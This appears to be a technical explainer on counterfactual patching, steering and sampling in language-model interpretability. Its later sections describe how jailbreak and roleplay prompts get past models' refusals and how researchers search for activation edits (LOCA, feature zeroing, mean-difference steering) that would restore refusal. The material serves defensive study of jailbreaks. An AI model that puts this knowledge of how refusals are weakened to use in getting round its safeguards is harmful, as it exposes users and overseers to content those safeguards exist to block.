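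### The case for Gumbel noise

A researcher cannot learn the coupling by sampling from a model, even a million times with a patch and a million times without it. Samples provide estimates of only the two sets of probabilities, and every row of the table above is compatible with the same two sets. Having the model's weights would not help either, because they determine the logits, while the coupling depends on how the software turns logits into a token. The choice of Gumbel noise therefore needs another justification.

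Stability is part of it, but does not single out one rule. In the three-token example, both inverse-CDF orders in the table are stable but give opposite answers. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the Gumbel-max rule is not the only stable one.

Ravfogel and colleagues draw their main argument from psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of human choice, in which each option has a fixed value, independent random noise is added to each value, and the person picks the option with the highest total. They use a 1977 theorem by John Yellott to show that, with more than two options and the logits as the fixed values, this process matches the softmax probabilities only if the noise has a Gumbel distribution.

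The theorem rules out other kinds of noise only for samplers that add independent noise to every logit. An inverse-CDF sampler instead draws a single random number per token. Ravfogel and colleagues say they chose their sampler based on precedent and simplicity, and they expect later work to try alternatives. A counterfactual from hindsight sampling therefore depends on an assumption about the sampler, even when the logits are exact.

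*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule and discusses further doubts about stability. It cites Haugh and Singal (2023), who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and who found cases where it permits the kind of counterfactual it was meant to exclude.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max rule always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared. In the three-token example, B has a probability of 0.25 in a fresh patched run, but 0.8 given that B appeared in the original run. The increase is reasonable if the token plays the same role in both runs, but harder to defend if the patch changes what the token means. For example, "B" might label one answer to a question before the patch, while the model is writing something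 else afterwards.

### Side effects of edits and steering

Ravfogel and colleagues used hindsight sampling to test whether common interventions change only what they are supposed to change. They altered GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b in several ways:

- MEMIT, a method that edits facts by adjusting the weights of multilayer perceptrons, moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL and the habitat of koalas from Australia to New Zealand in another. They could not get the method to work on LLaMA3-8b.
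- Steering for gender transformed activations at layer 16 of both models so that the average and spread for biographies of male professors matched those for female professors.
- Steering for honesty shifted the outputs of LLaMA3-8b's attention modules to encourage truthful answers.
- Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, turned LLaMA3-8b into LLaMA3-8b-Instruct.

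For each pair of original and altered models, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and let the original model continue each for up to 25 tokens. They then generated the counterfactual continuation from the altered model. Few of the sentences were related to the Louvre, koalas, or the other targets, so a precise intervention should have left most continuations unchanged. They measured the difference between the two continuations by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length.

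The two MEMIT edits had the smallest side effects, with edit distances of 10–15%. Many sentences stayed the same, but after the koala edit, the model described a moth as native to south-eastern Switzerland and northern Italy instead of south-eastern Mexico and northern Central America. Instruction tuning changed the output more. For example, the original model described conchiolins as "peyote" or "mescal buttons", while the tuned model described them as eggshell proteins.

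These distances depend on the coupling rule as well as the intervention. The Gumbel-max rule favours the original tokens, so another rule could give larger distances for the same intervention. Comparisons between interventions are more informative than the absolute distances, because the rule was the same for every intervention.

A further test used 75 sentences in which the original GPT2-XL had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. With the Louvre edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual sentences placed the museum in Rome, and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. The 45.4% does not measure the edited model's ordinary failure rate, because the test used only sentences that had mentioned Paris, and the Gumbel-max rule makes the original token more likely to reappear. Three of the 13 prompts also contained the word "Paris", which the edit could not remove.

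Other details changed along with the city. In one example, the original model wrote that the Louvre was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and the edited model wrote that it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such changes may be side effects of the edit or reflect associations the model already had between a city and the text that follows it. An ideal edit might well change the founder, since a museum in Rome would have had a different one, but edit distance does not distinguish such sensible consequences from unwanted side effects.

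### How one token changes the rest of a reply

Once a patch changes one token, the later tokens can also differ, as they can after a rounding difference, even if the researcher removes the patch at that point. If each token has a 1% chance of changing when all the earlier ones have stayed the same, a 200-token reply has about a 13% chance of staying the same throughout.

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short story with "either a happy or a sad ending". It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island but ends up losing everything. They then changed her name to "Maeve" in the first sentence and regenerated the rest at the same temperature. With fresh sampling noise, the wording diverged after a few tokens. With the original noise, the new story matched the old one for the next sentence and the start of the one after, then diverged. In that version, Maeve wishes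 for her lost love to return and the story ends happily, so changing the name was enough to change the ending even with the noise held fixed.

Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship had a smaller effect, leaving the story the same until its last few words. A reader could not have predicted from the two edits which one would change the ending.

To measure this more systematically, they generated replies to 2,000 questions from a collection of real chats, using Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They replaced one token in the first or second half of each reply and regenerated everything after it. For both models and across a range of sampling settings, reusing the noise gave text closer to the original than fresh draws did. In a further test on Llama 3, reusing the original draws with inverse-CDF sampling also gave closer text than fresh draws did, but not as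 close as the Gumbel-max rule produced.

Shared noise becomes less meaningful after the replies diverge because the method matches it by position. The noise that made "island" more likely as the 60th token of the original reply will do the same in the new reply, whatever the sentence there is about. If the new reply has one extra word near the beginning, all the later noise applies to the wrong place in the text. The counterfactual text is still well defined, but its later parts depend less and less on what happened in the factual run. A claim that the model would have opened with a refusal is therefore easier to interpret than a claim about the last paragraph of a long answer.

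### What a researcher can claim

A researcher who has a log of the sampler's random draws can determine exactly what text the software would have produced with the patch. Chatzi and colleagues keep this log small by storing the state of the random number generator, which takes only a few integers per step, and regenerating the noise when they need it, instead of storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. The log must also include the sampling settings and the sampler's code, and the logits must be reproducible.

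Recording only the random number generator's initial seed may not be enough. Chatzi and colleagues restart generation partway through a reply, and a generator restarted from its seed would then produce the random values for the first token instead of those for the next one. The seed can work if the researcher reruns the whole reply from the original prompt, each token uses the same number of random values, and no other request shares the generator.

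An exact replay can still give an arbitrary answer. If the software uses inverse-CDF sampling, the counterfactual token may depend on the order of the vocabulary, as it did with A, B and C. It is then true that the user would have received C, but that result depends as much on how the tokens were numbered as on the patch. A company that wants informative replays could build the Gumbel-max rule into its sampler and log the generator's states. The coupling would then be part of how the software samples, so nobody would have to assume it.

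Without a log, a researcher can assume a coupling and report the result conditional on it, for example "under the Gumbel-max rule, B would have remained with probability 0.8". Repeating the analysis with another coupling shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. Many services restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues treat this restriction as part of the model's computation, so they can use the same method. But if the patch removes the observed token from the permitted set, that token could not have appeared under any coupling.

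An investigator can avoid the assumption by reporting bounds, for example that with the patch the model would have refused in between 43% and 86% of the runs in which it complied. These bounds are enough to conclude that the patch had a substantial chance of preventing compliance, but not that it probably would have. If a patch raises the probability of refusal from 0.01 to 0.99, the bounds are nearly as informative as a log of the random draws.

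The least demanding option is to generate many replies with the patch and many without it, and to claim only that the patch changes the probability of refusal on this prompt. This requires no coupling and works for outcomes that depend on a whole reply, and the claim is still more specific than an average over prompts. With 100 replies in each condition, estimated refusal probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 would have 95% margins of error of about 9 and 10 percentage points. With 1,000, the margins fall to about 3 points. Any bounds derived from these estimates have to account for these errors.

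Resampling can also start partway through a reply, which is useful when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The researcher keeps the recorded text up to some point, applies the patch only from there on, and generates the rest many times. The kept text needs no coupling because the patch cannot affect it. Repeating this at successive points shows where the patch could still have changed the outcome. If the patch raises the probability of refusal from 0.3 to 0.6 at the start of the reasoning but only from 0.02 to 0.03 after the tenth sentence, then by that sentence the model was very likely to comply with or without the patch.

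## Choosing the replacement activation

A claim about one prompt is incomplete without the replacement value, because the choice of value can change the answer. Two investigators can patch the same site on the same prompt and score the output the same way, yet reach opposite answers because one inserted zeros and the other inserted an activation from another prompt. Both answers can be correct, since they are about different counterfactuals.

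### Five replacement values on one prompt

A small network from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, makes the differences easy to follow. The site holds four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three later units read from it:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

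The network outputs class A if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is above zero, and class B otherwise. Grant and colleagues leave the classes abstract. Suppose that A means "Mary" and B means "John", and that the network's four inputs are versions of the shopping sentence:

| Prompt | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| John gives the bag, at the shops | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Mary |
| John gives the bag, at the school | (0, 1, 1, 0) | Mary |
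| Mary gives the bag, at the shops | (0, 0, 1, 0) | John |
| Mary gives the bag, at the school | (0, 0, 1, 1) | John |

The third prompt is the factual run. Would the output have been "Mary" if the activation had been different?

Replacing the activation with zeros shows what the model would output if the site contributed nothing. This is easy to reproduce and needs no other prompts. In the small network, the patch leaves no unit active, and the network outputs "John" whenever no unit is active. The patch therefore changes "Mary" to "John" on the first prompt, but it can't change an output that is already "John". When the output stays "John", that doesn't show that the site is irrelevant to the answer. Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider zero a principled choice unless it is the site's default value. It is the default for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that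 re-expresses an activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero at any one time.

Replacing the activation with its mean over a dataset shows what the model would have output with a typical value at that site. Unlike zero, the mean preserves what the prompts have in common, such as that a name comes next. The researcher has to specify the dataset, because the mean over general text differs from the mean over shopping sentences. The mean over the four prompts is (0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25), and patching it in leaves the output as "John".

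A mean can also be a value that no prompt produces. The two activations from prompts where John gives the bag have an average of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Each activation leads to "Mary", but their average activates no unit and leads to "John". An investigator who used this average to represent "John gives the bag" would wrongly conclude that the site doesn't distinguish between the givers.

Patching in an activation from a random prompt tests whether the output depends on what is specific to the original prompt at that site. The model really computes the replacement value, but the value can differ from the original in many ways at once. Suppose a recipe produces (2, 0, 3, 0) and a weather report produces (0, 0, 3, 0). The recipe's activation changes the output to "Mary", and the weather report's leaves it at "John". A researcher can't learn anything about who gave the bag from either result. With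 many random prompts, a researcher can report how often a replacement changes the answer, but the result of a single replacement is nearly uninterpretable.

A matched source prompt differs from the factual prompt in one chosen respect. Patching in its activation at a given site tests whether the information that site carries about the difference is enough to change the output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses source prompts for its tests. It cites the argument that components then take only values they would actually have on some input, whereas noise or constants can give them values they would not.

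They also point out that the source prompt largely defines the task. If the source sentence replaces one of the original names with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the correct recipient to a random name, not whether it produces the correct recipient. An unnoticed second difference between the prompts is especially misleading when only one prompt is tested. If the source sentence has a different giver and a different word order, either could have changed the answer.

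Steering adds a vector to the factual activation to test whether moving this run's activation in a chosen direction would have changed the output. The mean activation over the John-gives prompts minus the mean over the Mary-gives prompts is the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding half of this vector leaves the output as "John", and adding all of it changes the output to "Mary".

| Replacement value | Activation | Active units | Output |
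|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0, 0) | none | John |
| Mean of the four prompts | (0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25) | none | John |
| Random prompt: recipe | (2, 0, 3, 0) | $u_1$ | Mary |
| Random prompt: weather report | (0, 0, 3, 0) | none | John |
| Matched source prompt | (1, 0, 1, 0) | $u_1$ | Mary |
| Steering at strength 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25, 1, −0.25) | none | John |
| Steering at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | $u_3$ | Mary |

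### Values the model would never produce

Steering at full strength changed the output to "Mary" through $u_3$, a unit that is inactive on all four ordinary prompts. On the ordinary prompts where John gives the bag, "Mary" comes from $u_1$ or $u_2$. The patched run reached the expected answer through a computation that the model doesn't use on the ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway.

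It is still true that the output would have been "Mary" had the activation been (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), but this does not show that the model normally produces "Mary" this way. Which pathway an edit used matters to someone explaining why the model gave a harmful reply, but it may not matter to an investigator who only wants to know whether the edit would have prevented that reply.

The same vector can also work through different routes on different prompts. Adding it to the other Mary-gives prompt produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates $u_1$ but not $u_3$. Steering succeeds on both prompts, but it depends on the hidden pathway in only one of them.

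Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point between natural activations of the intended class and checking whether the effect survives. In their example the effect disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural value caused the change. However, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average that the network treats as "John". Moving the activation there removes the effect on both prompts, including the one whose output changed through an ordinary unit. The effect's disappearance is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pathway when the points between natural activations are themselves unnatural.

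Combining parts of two natural activations can also produce an unnatural one. Suppose a site holds two numbers and its natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first number from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such swaps will produce an activation outside the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. Replacing the whole vector avoids this problem at the site, but the new vector may still never have occurred alongside the activations at other positions.

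Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods in real models: steering along a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned parts of an activation between prompts. In each case, the patched activations were further from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ changes nothing later. Others have no effect on one prompt but change the output on another. In an extended version of the small network, the same patched activation leads to class A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75, but to a third class when it is above 0.75.

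### An illusion in subspace patching

Researchers often replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, in the hope of changing one property and leaving the rest alone. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 and $h_s$ is the activation from the source prompt, the replacement value is

$$h' = h_0 + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_0)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even though the model does not store the property along $v$. For the patch to work, the two prompts' activations must differ along $v$, and moving the activation along $v$ must affect later layers. Both conditions can hold when $v$ is the sum of two unrelated directions, rescaled to length 1. Along the first, called disconnected, the activations differ between the prompts, but this difference has no effect on later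 layers. Along the second, called dormant, a change could alter the output, but the activations normally have the same value on both prompts. The difference along the disconnected direction makes the patch large, and the patch then also moves the activation along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Patching the third unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third unit still holds 1, so this patch has created a new route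 to the output through the second unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect on the output. The task was to make the model treat the two names in an indirect-object sentence as if they had appeared in the opposite order. They searched two sites at the final token position: the hidden activations of layer 8's multilayer perceptron, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream after layer 8. A matrix converts the perceptron's 3,072 hidden activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space have no effect on anything later.

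The table gives the average reduction in the correct name's lead over the other name, followed in brackets by the share of answers that flipped. A reduction above 100% means that the other name leads on average.

| What they patched | Multilayer perceptron | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
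| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Every part of the residual stream is connected to something later, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three important attention heads don't use. In the multilayer perceptron, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the original answer. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the multilayer perceptron's weights with random numbers. Finding an effective direction is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the property at that site.

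### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop the search method, object to the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information across many units.

They first argue that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the unit that carries the input.

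This result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a vector of length 1, and stretching the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection. Stretching the illusory direction's remainder to length 1 also brings the output back to 5, because this network has only one output and so only one direction in its hidden layer affects it. Both directions pass the test after rescaling, so we cannot use the copying network to tell whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the directions artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates gives the illusory direction the role of the third unit.

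Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the multilayer perceptron flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They warn that a percentage reduction can exaggerate a small effect. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of that name's lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a reduction of nearly half is large for a single component, because several components usually contribute to an answer and three such reductions would reverse it. The low flip rate matters more for a claim that the model would have output the other name, and the patch changed so few answers that there was little success to misinterpret.

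This objection doesn't apply to Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on facts. They trained directions in GPT2-XL that made it, for example, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part, and patching the whole multilayer perceptron did almost nothing. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and would probably not work on others. In their view, such a direction shows only that some patch can make the model return the source prompt's answer. Someone investigating a single harmful reply can easily make the same mistake by training a direction on the prompt they want to explain.

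### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which successful patches use a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but a patch could activate them by pushing later activations out of their usual range. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could tell which patches depended on them.

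Liu and Chen tested two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that", and choosing a singular or plural verb. They scored how well a hidden pathway can be detected from the distance between the patched activation and the nearest natural one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score on the pronoun task was between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. They suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to alter the model's choice when a hidden pathway helps, whereas genuine successes often need a larger change. An investigator therefore can't rule out a hidden pathway by showing that a replacement value looks typical.

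Their own test checks whether the patch works by pushing later neurons outside their usual ranges. They record each later neuron's range on normal runs with the same output, rerun the patched prompt with each of those neurons kept within its range, and measure how much of the preference for that output disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

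Trained directions were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended on them. In GPT-2 Small, penalising unnatural later activations during training cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty was much less effective when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the part of the activation that carried the genuine signal.

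These results don't show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods seemed to depend on out-of-range neurons, and none of the successes from whole-activation patches did. Directions trained under similar restrictions were the exception. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of their 154 successes on the verb task showed signs of a hidden pathway. The same measure had detected 80% to 94% of the planted pathways that used out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations, so the low rates rule out only pathways that use out-of-range neurons.

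### Controls for one prompt

Suppose an activation from the John-gives prompt changes the answer when patched into the run on the Mary-gives prompt, and the investigator attributes the change to who gave the bag. If the rerun is sound, it is enough to show that this particular activation changes the answer, but the investigator's explanation needs further evidence.

The investigator can start by patching in activations from several source prompts in which John gives something to Mary, varying the place, the object and the wording. If nearly all of them change the answer to "Mary", the effect probably comes from what the prompts share. If only the original source prompt changes the answer, the effect probably comes from some other detail of that prompt.

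Other source prompts should leave the model's answer unchanged. A sentence in which Mary gives John a book at the library has a different object and place from the original but the same giver and recipient, so patching in its activation should leave "John" as the answer. If the model answers "Mary", the patch is probably disrupting the computation rather than transferring information about the giver. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes some source prompts with the same correct answer as the original and some with a different one.

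A random change of equal size tests whether the answer was simply fragile. With $r$ a random vector of length 1, the replacement value is

$$h' = h_0 + \lVert h_s - h_0 \rVert\, r$$

If 40 of 100 such random vectors also change the answer to "Mary", the original patch's effect is unremarkable. If none does, the direction matters as well as the size. But this test is easy to pass, because an activation has thousands of dimensions and a random vector may barely affect the ones that later layers use. A harder version uses differences between the activations of unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length.

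The investigator can vary the strength of the patch by using $h_0 + \lambda(h_s - h_0)$, where $\lambda = 0$ gives the factual activation and $\lambda = 1$ the source activation. The explanation gains support if the logit difference moves steadily towards "Mary" and the answer changes by the time $\lambda$ reaches 1. If the answer changes only when $\lambda$ is far above 1, the model may be responding to an activation it would never produce. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Even a smooth response does not prove that the mechanism is normal. In the small network, the steering vector changes the answer at a strength of two thirds, and from there up to full strength $u_3$ is the only active hidden unit.

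Patching neighbouring layers and positions shows whether a patch's effect fits a plausible flow of information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how models complete rhyming couplets. They took activations from a run on a first line with a different rhyme and inserted them, one layer at a time, at either the last word of the line or the line break after it. In Gemma-3-27B, patches at the last word worked in early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30, just as patches at the line break began to work. At layer 33, the line-break patch produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples. Someone who had patched only the last word at that layer might have concluded that the model wasn't using the rhyme.

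The rate also varied between prompts, from 40% to 90% across the five pairs that Ma and Rui tested at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patches at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even though a probe could detect the coming rhyme there. Steering vectors led to the same conclusions for all three models, though they needed far more data. This agreement between two kinds of replacement value makes it less likely that the results come from a peculiarity of either method.

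An effect that appears when patching one layer but not the layers just before and after it is suspect, unless information was moving between positions at that layer. An effect of similar size at a position that should be irrelevant is also suspect. When the patch covers only one direction, the investigator should also patch the whole component that contains it. If patching the direction changes the output but patching the whole component does not, the first patch may have activated a dormant pathway, or another part of the component may be cancelling the effect.

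The controls will sometimes give conflicting results. If activations from five of eight source prompts in which John is the giver change the answer and the other three don't, the investigator should look for a difference between the two groups, such as the object or the order of the names. Until they find it, they can report that those five activations would have changed the answer on this prompt, but not that changing the giver would have.

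## Searching for a change that would have produced a given output

In the experiments described so far, a researcher chose a replacement activation and then looked at the output. An investigator studying a harmful reply often starts instead with the output they wanted, a refusal, and searches for a change to the activations that would have produced it. Some change almost always works if the investigator can overwrite a whole vector with any values, so it is more useful to find how small a change would have been enough.

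### The search as an optimisation problem

Let $E$ be the set of edits that the investigator allows at the chosen sites, and let $R$ be the set of outputs that count as refusals. The search is for

$$\min_{e \in E} \ \mathrm{size}(e) \quad \text{such that} \quad y_{h \leftarrow h_0 + e}(x_0) \in R$$

Researchers have long applied the same idea to prompts, where a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) cautions that a small change found in practice is not necessarily the smallest possible. This limitation also applies when searching for changes to activations.

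The investigator also has to define "small". One change of length 10 is smaller than three perpendicular changes of length 1 if size means the number of changes, but larger if size means how far the activation moves, because the three together move it only $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$.

Checking every edit is rarely possible. Suppose an edit may change any of 125,000 directions at any of 600 token positions in one layer. That gives 75 million single changes and about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so researchers have to guess which changes are worth trying.

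### How LOCA searches

Kumar and Ahuja present such a method, LOCA, in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. It needs a jailbreak prompt that worked and the same harmful request in plain form, which the model refuses. All the replacement values come from the run on the plain request.

Each patch changes the activation along one direction at one token position in one layer. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, and researchers can often describe what a direction represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. Let $h_i$ be the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $r_i$ the matching activation from the plain request, and $v$ a direction of length 1. As in the one-direction patches described earlier, the patch gives $h_i$ the same component along $v$ as $r_i$ and leaves the rest of $h_i$ unchanged.

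A jailbreak is usually much longer than the plain request, so it is not obvious which tokens match. LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until it is as long as the jailbreak. The formatting tokens after the user's message are the same in both prompts, so LOCA pairs them directly.

The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Run both prompts and record the probabilities for the first token of the reply.
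2. For every token and direction, estimate how much a patch would bring the jailbreak's probabilities closer to the plain request's.
3. Make the patch with the best estimate.
4. Rerun the later layers, recompute all the estimates, and repeat.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities on the plain request and $q$ those on the patched jailbreak. It is zero when the two agree. The estimate in step 2 is

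$$\big(\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\big)\,\big(v \cdot (r_i - h_i)\big)$$

The first factor is the rate at which $D$ changes as the activation moves along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move it. If $D$ falls by 0.4 per unit and the patch moves the activation by 1.5 units, the estimated change is −0.6. One backward pass through the network gives the rates for all tokens and directions, so the search needs only one patched run for each change it makes. Kumar and Ahuja compared estimated and actual changes for 28,000 patches on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors at layer 3, the earliest they tested.

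Taking the best change at each step does not guarantee the smallest set. Suppose the model refuses once a score reaches 1. Change A adds 0.6, while B and C add 0.5 each. A overlaps with the other two, so A with either B or C gives only 0.9, but B and C together give 1. The search picks A first and ends up with all three, although B and C would have been enough. LOCA's count is therefore an upper limit on the number of changes needed. An investigator may be able to lower it by undoing each change in turn and dropping it if the model still refuses.

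### How many changes it took

Kumar and Ahuja used 10,800 jailbreak prompts written with 35 methods. They kept test prompts for which an automated grader judged that the model refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak. This left 225 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 222 for Qwen-3-8B, 334 for Gemma-2-2B and 438 for Gemma-3-27B. They allowed up to 20 changes per prompt.

On Llama, LOCA needed an average of six to eight changes in early layers, and it restored the expected first token on every prompt from layer 7. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine changes from layer 36 onwards, Qwen about ten at layer 22, and Gemma-2-2B about twelve at layer 10. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja counted each failure as 20 changes, so the averages for those methods are underestimates.

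The earlier methods were designed to find directions that affect refusal in general, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them. Both averaged the rates over all tokens and chose all 20 changes at the start. When Kumar and Ahuja made LOCA do both as well, its results on Gemma-2-2B got worse. Restoring the separate rates for each token did not bring the results back to those of the full method, so recomputing the estimates after each patch also helped.

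Fewer changes are needed in later layers partly because of the architecture, in which the prediction comes to depend only on the final position's vector. So a short list of changes is more informative at layer 7 than near the output.

LOCA tests for refusal by checking whether the most probable first token matches the one on the plain request. This is quick to compute, but a reply can begin like a refusal and then comply. In 102 of 1,018 Llama pairs (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 Gemma-2 pairs (5.5%), the refusal and the harmful reply began with the same word, often "I". Such a pair can pass the test before any activation is changed.

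Kumar and Ahuja also had the automated grader judge full replies for 50 Llama prompts. LOCA left fewer harmful replies than the other two methods at every layer. But Kumar and Ahuja generated those replies after making all 20 changes, so the average of six changes is based only on the first token.

A successful LOCA search proves that a particular edit of at most 20 such changes in this layer would have given the reply to one prompt the same first token as the refusal. If the search fails, such an edit could still exist, because LOCA tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed edits.

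### Removing what the attack added

Another approach is to remove features that became active under the attack. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried this on Llama-2-7B-chat in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They paired 30 attack prompts with harmless prompts, and four of the attacks succeeded. For each of the four, they identified features that were active on the attack prompt but had no counterpart on the harmless one, and set the three most active to zero. The model still did not refuse any of the four attack prompts.

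Wagle and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, and that other features compensate when some are removed. They mention a preliminary analysis of compensation but do not present it. Their choice of features and layers could explain the results more simply. They chose the three features by level of activity, which may not reflect influence on the output, and those features accounted for only about 15% of the activation that had newly appeared. They also examined at most the first ten layers, although their data suggested that safety-related processing continues in later layers.

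Low coverage cannot explain all four failures. One case had only three new features, so zeroing three should have removed them all, but the model still did not refuse. Either the relevant change was somewhere else, or the attack worked by weakening something that promotes refusal. Zeroing new features cannot restore an activation that the attack suppressed, whereas LOCA can increase activations as well as reduce them.

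The measurement may also have missed some refusals. Replies in the examples stop after ten tokens, and if the patched replies had the same limit, any later refusal would have gone unnoticed. One reply that counted as a successful attack began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which could as easily open a refusal, though Wagle and colleagues report that it went on to give technical content.

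Zeroing these three features did not restore refusal on any of the four prompts. Some other small edit might have, and LOCA's results on a newer Llama model suggest that such an edit often exists. Zero successes in four attempts is also weak evidence about how often this kind of removal works. If the four prompts were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

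### Adding back an average difference

An investigator can also derive an edit from a group of prompts. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a role, a scenario and instructions. For every harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. They selected the requests that a model refused when asked directly but did not refuse inside the roleplay.

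The edit applies to the formatting tokens that come just before the reply. At those tokens, Chowdhury and colleagues computed the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, once for the plain prompts and once for the roleplay prompts. The vector they added to each roleplay run was

$$r = \big(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\big)_{\text{plain}} - \big(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\big)_{\text{roleplay}}$$

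where each $\mu$ is a mean activation over the group. The aim was to put back the part of the harmful–harmless difference that the roleplay had weakened.

With the best layer and strength for each roleplay template, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every request across all four templates and both benchmarks. Depending on the template and benchmark, Gemma-2-9B refused 76% to 100% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B refused 71% to 100%. On Qwen3-14B, the same method raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points for one template and by 0.2 for another.

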